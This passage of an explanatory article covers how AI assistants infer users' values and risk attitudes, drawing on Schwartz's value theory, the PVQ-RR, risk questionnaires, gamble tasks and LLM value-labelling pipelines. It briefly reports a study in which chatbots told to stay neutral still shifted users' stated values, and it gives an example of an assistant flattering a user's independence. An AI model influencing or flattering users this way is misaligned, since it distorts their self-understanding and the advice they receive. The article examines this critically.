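# Inferring Users' Values and Risk Attitudes from Conversation to Personalise AI Systems

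## What a user profile of values and risk attitudes contains

Many AI assistants adapt their answers to each user by drawing on a user profile, a stored description of that person. Some of the profile is fact, such as a job title or home town. The rest is judgement about what the person cares about and how much risk they will accept. Users seldom supply those judgements themselves, so the assistant infers them from what users say and do.

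A user might tell an assistant, "I left a safe job last year and never regretted it", and then ask how to invest their savings. The remark seems relevant to the question, but what it shows about the user is much less clear, and different readings lead to different advice.

| What the remark might show | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|
| The user likes novelty | Bring up less familiar kinds of investment |
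| The user wants to run their own affairs | Explain how to pick and manage investments, and leave the decision to the user |
| The user tolerates financial risk | Suggest more stocks and less cash |
| The employer was a bad one | Give the same advice as before |

Several of these could be true at once. Only a tolerance of financial risk would justify moving more of the savings into stocks, and nothing in the remark concerns investing. The lack of regret is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who quit and soon found better work has little reason to regret quitting, however nervous they were on the day.

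Designers' instructions to a model show what they want a profile to contain. *EpiPersona* (2026), a method for predicting which of two answers a particular user will prefer, has the model sort its guesses into stable and changing preferences. The stable ones cover personality, social identity or profession, and the user's "values, opinions, or attitudes", which share one field. The changing ones cover the style the user wants and their immediate goal. For the job-leaver, the immediate goal is investing the savings, and the remark about the job would be used to infer stable preferences. Combining values, opinions and attitudes in one field may do no harm when predicting which answer someone will like, but it is a poor basis for financial advice.

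### Values, beliefs, preferences and traits

Social scientists mostly treat values as deep-rooted, abstract motivations behind people's attitudes and actions, according to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023). The most widely used classification comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Three values in his classification are relevant to the job-leaver: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge) and security (safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society).

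Almost everyone wants some security and some independence, so the order in which a person ranks these goals is what characterises them. An action usually affects more than one value, and the trade-off between the competing values guides what people do (Schwartz, 2022). Someone who ranks security quite high could therefore still leave a safe job because independence mattered more on that occasion. Rankings also change with circumstances. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to put more weight on self-direction, and people who suffer economic hardship come to put more weight on security. After a year on a smaller income, the person who left the safe job may value security more than they did when they resigned.

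*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates values, which are what a person deems important, from beliefs, which are what a person views as true, and from preferences, which are what a person selects over something else. (Schwartz calls values a kind of belief tied to emotion, but the narrower usage is more helpful here.) The job-leaver's choice shows a preference for leaving over staying, but not the value behind it. They may have left mainly because of a belief, for instance that they could find another post within a month. Someone who held that belief could leave a safe job without caring much for novelty or independence, and a change in the job market would then change their behaviour without changing their values.

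Values also differ from personality traits. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi explain that traits describe how people tend to feel, think and behave, while values express motivations that may or may not show up in behaviour. In their example, someone who never does anything creative may still think creativity is important, but nobody would call that person creative. Similarly, a worker who prizes independence may spend twenty years in one office because of a mortgage, while another may change jobs every year out of restlessness and attach no importance to independence. If an assistant infers from the job changes that the second worker values independence, its advice may serve a goal that the worker does not have.

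### Risk attitude, risk perception and risk capacity

Risk attitude is how willing a person is to accept uncertain outcomes, either in general or in one domain such as money or health. Risk perception is how risky the person thinks a given option is. The two are easy to confuse because someone who sees no danger and someone who enjoys danger can act the same way.

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, pull them apart with a simple formula:

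Preference for an option = *a* × expected benefit + *b* × perceived risk + *c*

The number *b* is the person's attitude to perceived risk. It is negative for most people, which means that they find an option less attractive the riskier it seems to them. The number *a* is the weight they give to benefits, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose Ana and Ben both left safe jobs and expected the same benefits from leaving. Ana's skills are in demand, so she rated the risk of quitting at only 2 out of 10, but she strongly dislikes risk (*b* = −2). Ben rated the risk at 8 but hardly minds risk (*b* = −0.5). For both of them, risk reduced the appeal of quitting by 4 points. If they both then rate the risk of a stock fund at 7, risk reduces its appeal by 14 points for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. Ana and Ben could describe their decision to quit in the same words, but they need different advice.

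Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberger, which found that entrepreneurs differ from other managers in being overly optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more. Anyone who inferred entrepreneurs' risk attitudes from their careers alone would mistake this optimism for a greater liking for risk.

Risk attitudes may also vary by area of life. *DOSPERT Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Weber, 2003), a questionnaire that sorts risky activities by area of life, classifies starting a new career in one's mid-thirties and choosing an enjoyable career over a more prestigious one as social risks. It classifies putting 10% of a year's income into a new business venture as a financial risk. The labels are debatable, since giving up a steady salary also involves money. Still, leaving a job and buying volatile stocks are different enough that willingness to do one is doubtful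 evidence of willingness to do the other.

Risk capacity is how much loss a person can afford, regardless of how willing they are to take risks. The CFA Institute article *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* illustrates it with an imaginary investor, Christy, who has $1 million to invest for ten years. In the first version of the example, her future income covers all her spending and she will not need the money when the ten years end, so the right level of risk depends only on her willingness to trade possible losses for possible gains. In the second, she must spend the whole sum on a single purchase at the end of the ten years. Her willingness is unchanged, but the risk she can sensibly take shrinks as the date approaches and falls to zero in the last days.

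According to the article, capacity matters far more than willingness for most investors. The job-leaver's remark hints at a willingness to take risks, but it also raises the possibility that the user has no steady salary and can afford fewer losses than before. An assistant that considers only willingness could therefore recommend more risk to a user who can now bear less.

Financial regulators already separate a client's risk tolerance from their ability to bear losses. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, places risk tolerance under the client's investment objectives and ability to bear losses under their financial situation. It also lists job security among the facts that may affect the assessment. The term "risk profile", common in finance, covers both, so a risk attitude is only one part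 of it. The Ontario Securities Commission (2017) describes a risk profile as an overall assessment of the most suitable level of risk for an investor, drawing on subjective and objective factors.

### Passive inference and elicitation

An assistant can learn about a user through passive inference or elicitation. Passive inference means drawing conclusions from ordinary use, without asking questions designed to reveal a trait or value. The job remark allows passive inference because the user offered it in passing. Elicitation means asking questions or offering choices in order to learn a value or attitude. For example, ESMA recommends asking how large a loss the client would accept over a given period. It prefers this to asking whether the client feels comfortable with risk, which leaves each person to decide what "comfortable" means.

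Elicitation is probably the obvious choice for investment advice, but direct questions work only when people know the answer. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, point out that people can say whether they like horror films, but a novice investor may have no meaningful answer to "do you prefer ETFs or Bonds?" (ETFs are funds that trade on a stock exchange.) Their automated adviser therefore asked follow-up questions until it judged that it had covered a set list of preferences, which took a median of just over five minutes.

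Values pose a similar problem. Schwartz observes that their influence on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that people become aware of them mainly when an action sets one cherished value against another. Users are therefore unlikely to volunteer that they rank self-direction above security. The job-leaver's remark is better evidence than most small talk because leaving a safe job is the kind of decision that brings values into conflict. Yun and colleagues argue separately for passive inference, on the grounds that values are tied to feelings and motivate actions, and people naturally tell chatbots about both. The researchers therefore looked for values in a month of such conversations from 20 participants.

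Designers want profiles because one default answer does not suit everyone. Takayanagi and colleagues built their experiment around three invented investors whom no single stock recommendation would suit: one drawn to fast-growing healthcare companies, one who wants stable returns and regular dividends, and one who buys undervalued companies and tolerates short-term swings. A default also reflects the priorities of whoever chose it. Yun and colleagues cite a survey by Jakesch and others in which people who build AI put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public gave priority to safety, privacy and performance.

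There is some evidence that profiles help. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which records of users' past activity improved a model's personalised answers across several tasks. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested models on three conversational tasks and found that they could generally uncover preferences users had not stated, though success varied widely by task. Uncovering a preference is easier than measuring a value, since a preference may concern only the matter at hand.

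### Reliability, validity and correlation

An inferred score is the number a model assigns to a person from their words or behaviour. To judge whether a profile is accurate, researchers compare its inferred scores with other measures of the same values or risk attitudes. Three ideas from psychological measurement recur in these comparisons.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, then 80% of the variation in people's scores reflects something consistent about them, and 20% is noise from sources such as careless answers and odd wording. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model meant to score how much a user values stimulation could give the same conversation the same score on every run, but actually be measuring how talkative the user is.

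Convergent validity is the degree to which two measures meant to capture the same thing agree. Researchers usually express this agreement as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, a person's score on one measure exactly predicts their score on the other. At 0, the scores have no linear relationship, and below 0, high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other. The table illustrates three values of *r*, assuming that scores on both measures follow the normal bell curve.

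| Correlation | Of 100 people above average on one measure, how many are above average on the other | Variation the two measures share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 53 | 1% |
| 0.4 | about 63 | 16% |
| 0.8 | about 80 | 64% |

If there were no relationship, the middle column would be 50. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore barely better than a coin toss for any one person, though it could still be worth something to a company with a million users. At a correlation of 0.4, a model would put more than a third of above-average people in the below-average half.

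Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined 60 studies of traits and values and found that openness to experience, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality, correlates at 0.36 with valuing stimulation and at 0.52 with valuing self-direction. Openness is therefore related to these values but far from interchangeable with them. By comparison, two well-known questionnaires that both measure the five traits correlate with each other at between 0.83 and 0.97, depending on the trait, which is roughly the level that indicates strong convergent validity.

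All of these figures include a correction for unreliability, and it matters when reading other studies. Random error in either measure drags the observed correlation down:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the highest correlation one can expect to observe between them is about 0.75, even when both measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.4 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.53. A modest correlation may therefore understate how much a model has inferred about users. This does not make an individual user's score any safer to act on, because the assistant still has to use the noisy score.

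A harder problem, which no formula removes, is that a person's values are "not directly observable", as Yun and colleagues put it, so every check compares one imperfect measure with another. The usual benchmark is a questionnaire, in which people report on motives that, if Schwartz is right, they rarely notice. When an inferred score disagrees with the questionnaire, the model, the questionnaire or both may be wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because people who like to think of themselves as independent will present themselves that way in both the questionnaire and the stories they tell. The two measures will then match whether or not the self-image is accurate.

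Suppose the job-leaver's questionnaire puts security near the top of their values and their chat history puts it near the bottom. ESMA advises firms that find contradictions in what they know about a client to contact the client and resolve them. This is sensible, but it produces another self-report. Researchers can also use other kinds of evidence, such as choices with real money at stake or ratings by friends, though each has its own errors.

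## How questionnaires and gambles measure values and risk attitudes

Psychologists measure values mostly with questionnaires. They often measure risk attitudes the same way, but many economists prefer to watch people choose between gambles for real money. Because inferred scores are judged against these measures, flaws in the measures limit how well anyone can tell whether a profile is accurate.

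### Schwartz's circle of values

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces all basic values to three requirements of human survival: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need of groups to survive and prosper. Every society faces these requirements, so people everywhere are likely to recognise the same values.

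The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Leaving a job to start a business can satisfy both stimulation and self-direction, but few people would do it for security. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, and the last group is next to the first.

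| Group | Basic values in the group | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

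These ten values come from the original theory. The refined theory has 19, because it splits six of the ten and adds humility and face (protecting one's public image). Security, for example, becomes personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings) and societal security (stability in the wider society). The number of values is partly a matter of convenience, since neighbouring values blend into one another.

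Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the circle on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They drew a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. When they pooled the groups, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. Most individual groups matched the pooled map well, though Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed from it on one of its two dimensions.

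The circle is useful for inference because anything that goes with one value tends to go with its neighbours too. Religiosity has its strongest positive link with tradition, and the link weakens step by step in both directions around the circle until it reaches hedonism. Similarly, evidence that the job-leaver values stimulation is also weak evidence that they value self-direction and do not put security first. The circle is less useful for telling neighbouring values apart, and the advice may depend on that distinction. Someone who left for novelty may want different help with their savings from someone who left to be their own boss.

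### The PVQ-RR and its scoring

The main questionnaire for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It contains 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. Each portrait describes what matters to another person. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Most people finish in four to eight minutes.

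In an older questionnaire, Schwartz had people rate abstract terms such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives, which works only if they have already put their values into words. Portraits suit people who have not, because it is easier to recognise someone who wants the same things. Respondents also compare the person in the portrait with themselves. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, this keeps their attention on the one goal in the portrait, whereas comparing themselves with the other person might lead them to think about parts of their self-image unrelated to values.

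The portraits leave out any setting, such as work or family, because the theory treats basic values as applying across situations. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Users' statements to an assistant nearly always concern a particular setting, so an assistant's inferences about someone's priorities at work could be correct and still not match their PVQ-RR scores.

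Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three ratings for a value, then subtracts the person's average rating across all 57 portraits:

Centred score = mean of the value's three ratings − mean of all 57 ratings

Suppose the job-leaver rates the three stimulation portraits 5, 6 and 5, which average 5.33. If their mean rating across all 57 portraits is 4.40, their centred score for stimulation is 5.33 − 4.40 = +0.93, meaning they rate stimulation above their own average. Yun and colleagues scored their participants' questionnaires this way.

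Centring is meant to remove differences in how people use the scale. Another respondent might rate the stimulation portraits 4, 4 and 4, with an overall mean of 3.07. This person's raw score is lower than the job-leaver's, but the centred score is again +0.93, so stimulation is equally important to both of them relative to their other values. Schwartz's theory holds that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so the score should measure relative importance.

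Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's mean rating may itself be informative. Someone who rates every portrait low may care less about guiding principles than someone who rates them all high, and centring erases that difference. The loss could be large, because in five samples the mean rating was almost identical to the single dimension that best summarised people's raw answers, and that dimension accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation.

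Centring also makes the 19 scores add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. A user who comes to care more about achievement will appear to care less about something else, even if their other raw ratings stay the same. A model's accuracy at predicting raw PVQ-RR answers is therefore not comparable with its accuracy at predicting centred scores.

A centred score still has to be compared with other people's scores. Across the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch, the median group average was +0.79 for caring about people close to oneself, −0.11 for stimulation and −1.40 for power over other people. The job-leaver's +0.93 for stimulation is therefore unusually high, but the same score for caring would be fairly ordinary. A model could get much of a stranger's ranking right by guessing the usual order, without having learned anything about that person.

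### Errors and distortions in value scores

The PVQ-RR is fairly reliable, but using only three portraits per value leaves a good deal of noise. Researchers usually estimate its reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how consistently people answer the items for the same value. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 values and 0.84 for the four broad groups. Some values had much lower averages, including achievement (0.60), personal security (0.58) and humility (0.47).

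These figures cap the accuracy any model can demonstrate. Even perfect estimates of how much each user cares about personal security would be expected to correlate with the questionnaire's scores at only about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. Shorter questionnaires make worse benchmarks. The PVQ-RR's alpha for the ten original values averaged 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey.

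Alpha measures consistency within one sitting, so it cannot show whether a person would give similar answers next year. Psychologists generally find that people's value priorities change slowly, over years, but the values people report at a given moment shift more easily. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas and complete a different third of the PVQ-RR after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the chatbots not to promote any value or recommend a decision.

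The people who chatted still shifted towards openness to change and self-enhancement, relative to conservation and self-transcendence. Their shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points larger than that of people who only read, depending on the chatbot. By the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. A researcher who gives users the PVQ-RR straight after a chat may therefore measure a temporary effect of the chat along with their lasting values.

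People's response styles also distort scores. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and centring corrects for this reasonably well because the habit raises all their ratings. Centring corrects much less for the wish to look good, which raises only some ratings. Suppose a respondent adds one point to each of the six benevolence portraits to seem kind. Their overall mean rises by 6 ÷ 57, or about 0.1, so their centred benevolence scores still rise by about 0.9. Their centred scores for all the other values fall by about 0.1, although they answered those portraits honestly.

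The PVQ-RR's response scale partly allows for this. It has four grades of similarity and only two of dissimilarity, because people tend to think it desirable to call values important. The extra grades help to separate people whose answers would otherwise cluster at the top of the scale, but they do not show who is exaggerating.

Culture matters mainly when researchers compare people from different countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that most values had much the same meaning across their 49 groups, so researchers can compare how people in each group rank them. The evidence did not support comparing the groups' average scores, because people in two countries who care equally about a value may still rate it differently. The three self-enhancement values were also hard to tell apart in some groups, especially in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis. The researchers suggest that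 people who face scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. An assistant with users around the world can therefore rank one user's values more safely than it can call that user more security-minded than someone in another country.

### Asking people how much risk they take

The simplest propensity measure is a single question about whether the respondent is generally willing to take risks or tries to avoid them. People answer on a scale from "not at all willing" to "very willing". The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of households, uses this question, and researchers have adapted it to particular areas such as money, health, work and driving.

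The DOSPERT scale, developed by Weber and colleagues, asks people how likely they would be to do specific risky things, such as going white-water rafting when the river is high in spring. Respondents receive separate scores for investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life. If they also rate how risky and how beneficial each activity seems, researchers can separate respondents' dislike of risk from their perception of it.

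Propensity measures are cheap to run, and financial companies often use them to meet their legal duty to assess clients. Some economists distrust them because people lose nothing by describing themselves as bold. The answers also lack a natural unit. A user who rates their willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10 has not said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $1,000, and another user might rate the same feeling as a 5.

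Frequency measures record how often people do risky things, for instance by asking how many cigarettes they smoke a day. The answers describe actual behaviour, but behaviour depends on more than attitude to risk. Someone without a car has little opportunity to drive dangerously, and a heavy smoker may be addicted rather than especially willing to take risks.

### Calculating risk attitude from gambles

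Behavioural measures replace self-description with choices. To turn choices into a number, economists often assume that people value money according to a formula such as this:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here *x* is the amount won, *u(x)* is its utility (how much it is worth to the person), and γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the person's aversion to risk. A γ of 0 means that only the average payout matters. A positive γ means that the person dislikes risk, and a negative one means that they like it. (At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of *x* instead.)

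Consider a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, for someone whose γ is 0.5:

1. The formula becomes u(x) = 2√x, so $100 has a utility of 20 and $0 has a utility of 0.
2. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.
3. A certain amount *c* is equally good if 2√c = 10, which gives *c* = $25.

The gamble pays $50 on average, but this person would accept any certain sum above $25 instead. The certain equivalent changes quickly with γ.

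| γ | Certain amount worth as much as a 50% chance of $100 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | $63 |
| 0 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $25 |
| 0.8 | $3 |

The result also depends on what *x* includes. The calculation above counted only the prize. If the same person has $10,000 in savings and *x* covers their total wealth, a γ of 0.5 makes the gamble worth $49.94, almost the full average payout. A γ estimated from small prizes therefore does not automatically apply to a decision about someone's life savings.

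Researchers estimate γ by working backwards from people's choices, and an assistant could in principle do the same with choices its users make anyway. A common tool is the price list, a series of paired gambles in which the riskier option gradually becomes more favourable. In the best-known version, published by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth.

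| Chance of the higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B | Choice if γ = 0 | Choice if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A | A |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B | A |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | B | A |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B | B |

The row at which a person switches from A to B gives a range for their γ. Someone who first chooses B at 70% has a γ between about 0.41 and 0.68, so they could value the earlier 50% chance of $100 anywhere from $11 to $31. No single γ fits someone who switches back and forth. Poor arithmetic can also look like caution, because a person who cannot weigh the odds may stay with the option whose payouts are close together.

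In the balloon task, participants pump up a balloon on a screen and earn a little money with each pump, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts before they stop. The usual score is the average number of pumps. In a common version, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point from 1 to 128 pumps, so stopping at 64 earns the most on average. Participants are not told this and have to learn from experience. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a person who always stops at 30 dislikes risk or believes that balloons burst early.

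### How well the measures agree

If all these methods measured one risk attitude, a person who scored as bold on one would usually score as bold on the others. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 propensity, nine behavioural and eight frequency. Most of the behavioural tasks paid real money.

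The average correlation between propensity and behavioural measures was only 0.06. Among behavioural measures it was 0.08, so a person's choices in one task were a very poor guide to their choices in another. The researchers also ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on every measure. Participants' average ranks across the behavioural tasks were almost what random shuffling would have produced.

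Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the question on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combining long-running surveys that covered 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Agreement was somewhat higher in their data, but the gap between self-reports and observed choices remained.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation in Frey and colleagues | Average correlation in Bagaïni and colleagues |
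|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two behavioural measures | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| One propensity, one behavioural | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

The surveys may have found a higher figure for propensity measures partly because they asked a narrower set of questions, whereas Frey and colleagues also included questionnaires on impulsivity, thrill-seeking and beliefs about gambling. Even so, 0.41 is below the 0.5 minimum that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* cites for measures meant to capture the same thing.

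Measures agree more closely when they concern the same area of life. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports that people's total DOSPERT scores correlated at 0.09 with their choice among gambles, while their scores on the financial part of the scale correlated at 0.18. Even at 0.18, the two measures share only about 3% of their variation.

Some of the disagreement is random error, especially in behavioural measures. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the average reliability of behavioural measures at 0.25, compared with 0.61 for propensity measures and 0.60 for frequency measures. This noise weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. Even if a typical propensity measure and a typical behavioural measure captured exactly the same trait, their expected correlation would be at most √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39.

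Noise explains only part of the low correlation. The observed value of about 0.1 is well below the ceiling of 0.39, and dividing it by that ceiling gives a noise-free correlation of only about 0.26. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of their measures for unreliability and still found a clear gap between behavioural measures and the rest. In the survey data, differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether both measures concerned the same area of life and whether both were of the same type.

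The case is less clear for pairs of behavioural measures. In the survey data, their average correlation is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.25, so noise could account for most of the disagreement. In the Basel and Berlin study, people's results on the same behavioural measure six months apart correlated at 0.46 on average, but different measures correlated at only 0.08. The choice of tasks may explain why the findings differ, since the surveys relied mostly on decisions about investment, gambling and insurance, while the laboratory study also included tasks with balloons, card games and traffic scenes. Corrections for noise are also untrustworthy when the measures are this unreliable, and Frey and colleagues cite advice to make them only when reliability is at least 0.7.

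### Whether people have a risk attitude to find

One explanation for these results is that people construct their preferences during a gambling task, based on how the task presents the options and whatever comes to mind, rather than starting with a fixed attitude to risk. If so, two tasks give different results because each helps create the preference it is supposed to measure.

*Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known experimental finding that people choose differently depending on how they learn the odds. They tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are when they read the odds as numbers, but smaller when they learn them by sampling outcomes. The same person might therefore refuse an investment after reading that it has a 5% chance of a large loss, but accept it after watching it do well for several years. An assistant that observed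 only one of these decisions would get a misleading idea of how the person handles risk.

The opposing view is that people have a stable risk attitude, which gambles measure badly. Frey and colleagues looked for a general factor, a single underlying score that helps explain a person's results on many measures at once. Intelligence researchers use the same method, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Frey and colleagues found a general factor and called it *R*. In the 109 people who repeated the measures after six months, *R* correlated with its earlier value at 0.85, a higher correlation than nearly any individual measure had.

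*R* explained about 19% of the variation in the 39 measures, or 61% of the 31% that all the factors explained together. Narrower factors, such as risk-taking with money, with health or at work, explained the rest of that 31%, so a person can be fairly bold in general and still be cautious with savings.

Self-reports are also more stable than gambles over longer periods. Mata and colleagues estimated that self-reported willingness to take risks correlates at about 0.5 with the same people's answers five years earlier, compared with about 0.2 for choices between lotteries. These correlations measure whether people keep the same order relative to one another, so they can be high even if everyone becomes more cautious with age.

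Self-reports could be stable just because self-images are stable. Someone who thinks of themselves as daring can give the same answer every year without taking any risks. Frey and colleagues answer this objection with research on impulsivity, a related trait. Ratings by people who know a person correlate at about 0.5 with that person's self-reports, but at only about 0.1 with their results on behavioural tasks. *R* also extended to risky habits such as smoking, although people reported these themselves.

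The two views conflict less than they first appear to, because they rest on different evidence. *R* explained little or none of the variation in behavioural measures, so the evidence for it comes mainly from how people describe themselves and their habits, while the case for constructed preferences comes mainly from gambles. People may well have a lasting general tendency to take or avoid risks that shows when they look back over their lives, and still form their preferences on the spot when they face an unfamiliar choice between lotteries.

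Differing definitions of risk-taking further widen the gap between questionnaires and gambles. Psychologists usually use the term for doing something rewarding that could also end in loss or harm, such as taking drugs. Economists more often use it for choosing options with more variable payouts, even if every possible payout is a gain. Nobody can lose money on the Holt and Laury list, so a person who fears losses but does not mind variable gains could look cautious on a questionnaire and bold on the list.

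"Risk tolerance" is therefore too vague a name for a score that an assistant infers. Developers should name the measure that the score predicts, such as the answer to the general risk question, the investment part of DOSPERT or the switching row on a price list. Evidence that a score predicts one of these measures is little evidence that it predicts the others. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.4 with users' answers to the general question, and those answers correlate at 0.06 with choices between gambles. If the scores are related to gambling choices only through those answers, the two will correlate at about 0.4 × 0.06, or 0.02.

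The job-leaver's remark is the user's own description of a past decision, so it resembles a propensity or frequency measure more than a gamble. It might help a model guess how the user would answer a question about taking risks at work. Even those answers would be noisy, since Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of propensity measures about work at 0.52, the lowest of any area they covered. An investment adviser instead needs to know what the user will do when their savings fall in value. Few studies have tested how well any of these measures predict real outcomes such as the contents of people's stock portfolios.

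## How a language model turns remarks into a value profile

Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, but an assistant has only what its users happen to type. Suppose the job-leaver has made four remarks to an assistant over several weeks.

| Remark | Kind of evidence | Value it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I left a safe job last year and never regretted it." | Reported action | Stimulation or self-direction | The employer was a bad one |
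| 2. "Family comes first for me." | Stated ideal | Benevolence | Most people would say this |
| 3. "Write my boss a speech about why bold companies win." | Request | Stimulation or achievement | The boss chose the topic |
| 4. "Exactly, I've always done things my own way." | Reaction to the assistant, which had just praised the user's independence | Self-direction | The user was accepting a compliment |

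Designers have tried at least three ways of turning such remarks into a profile. A model can label the values in each remark, answer a value questionnaire as if it were the user, or describe the user's values in ordinary sentences.

### Ideals, actions, requests and reactions

Stated ideals are the easiest evidence to label because the user more or less names the value. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used only stated ideals to catalogue users' values in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion mentions costs and says that they want to strengthen family bonds. The researchers would record "family bonds", but would not infer from the mention of costs that the user cares about including poorer relatives. With this limit, which they set to protect privacy, they found no stated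 human value in 54.9% of the 308,210 conversations that remained after they removed mainly factual ones.

Reported actions are harder to interpret than professed ideals, but they usually require more of the user. Actions and ideals often conflict, which researchers call the value-action gap. Suppose the user who left their job says family comes first but works every weekend on a new business. They may be insincere, they may be working to support their family, or they may be failing to live as they would like.

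The purpose determines which evidence deserves more weight. The weekend work better predicts what the user will do next Saturday. The ideal may matter more if the user asks for help planning the coming year, because they may want to live up to it. Averaging the two into a middling score for benevolence hides the conflict between them, which is the most useful fact in the profile.

Users make many requests, but often on somebody else's behalf. Huang and colleagues recorded "authenticity" more often than any other human value, and it came up most in marketing, fiction and career materials. A marketer who asks for authentic copy is describing the copy, not necessarily their own values. Remark 3 shows what the boss wants to tell an audience, and the user may disagree with it. A request is better evidence about the user when they make it for themselves and could easily have asked for something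 else.

Reactions show which answers a user accepts, rejects or wants changed. But people react to a whole answer, so someone who rejects a cautious savings plan may dislike the caution or may just find the plan too long.

### Labelling each remark

The first design begins by dividing the text into passages. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built software that scores people's messages to friends, relatives and colleagues for ten basic values. The software starts a new passage whenever the messages stop for two hours. In pilot tests, cutoffs of less than one hour split single discussions, while cutoffs of more than four hours merged unrelated ones.

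Some systems then extract topics and the feelings attached to them. Yun and colleagues had a model pick two topics from each overlapping group of four messages, and their system scored the feeling about each topic from −6 to +6. The feeling matters because a topic alone does not reveal a value. Someone who keeps mentioning their old job may miss it or still be angry about it.

Next, a model labels the values. In Value Faces, it rates each value from 1 (the person expresses the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person expresses it strongly), or records "no data" if a passage contains no evidence about it. In pilot tests without this option, the model gave low ratings to values that had not come up, so a user who never mentioned tradition would have looked hostile to it.

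Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, split this step in two. One model rewrites a text as short statements that make sense on their own, such as "Leaving a secure job without regret". A second model judges whether each statement is relevant to a value, then estimates the probabilities that it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is the first probability minus the second, so 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.7. The writer's score for a value is the average over the relevant statements.

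Value Faces combines its ratings with a weighted average. The model gives each passage two further scores from 0 to 100, one for how informative the passage is about values in general and one for how clearly it shows the value in question. The weight is then:

Weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × informativeness ÷ 100) × clarity ÷ 100

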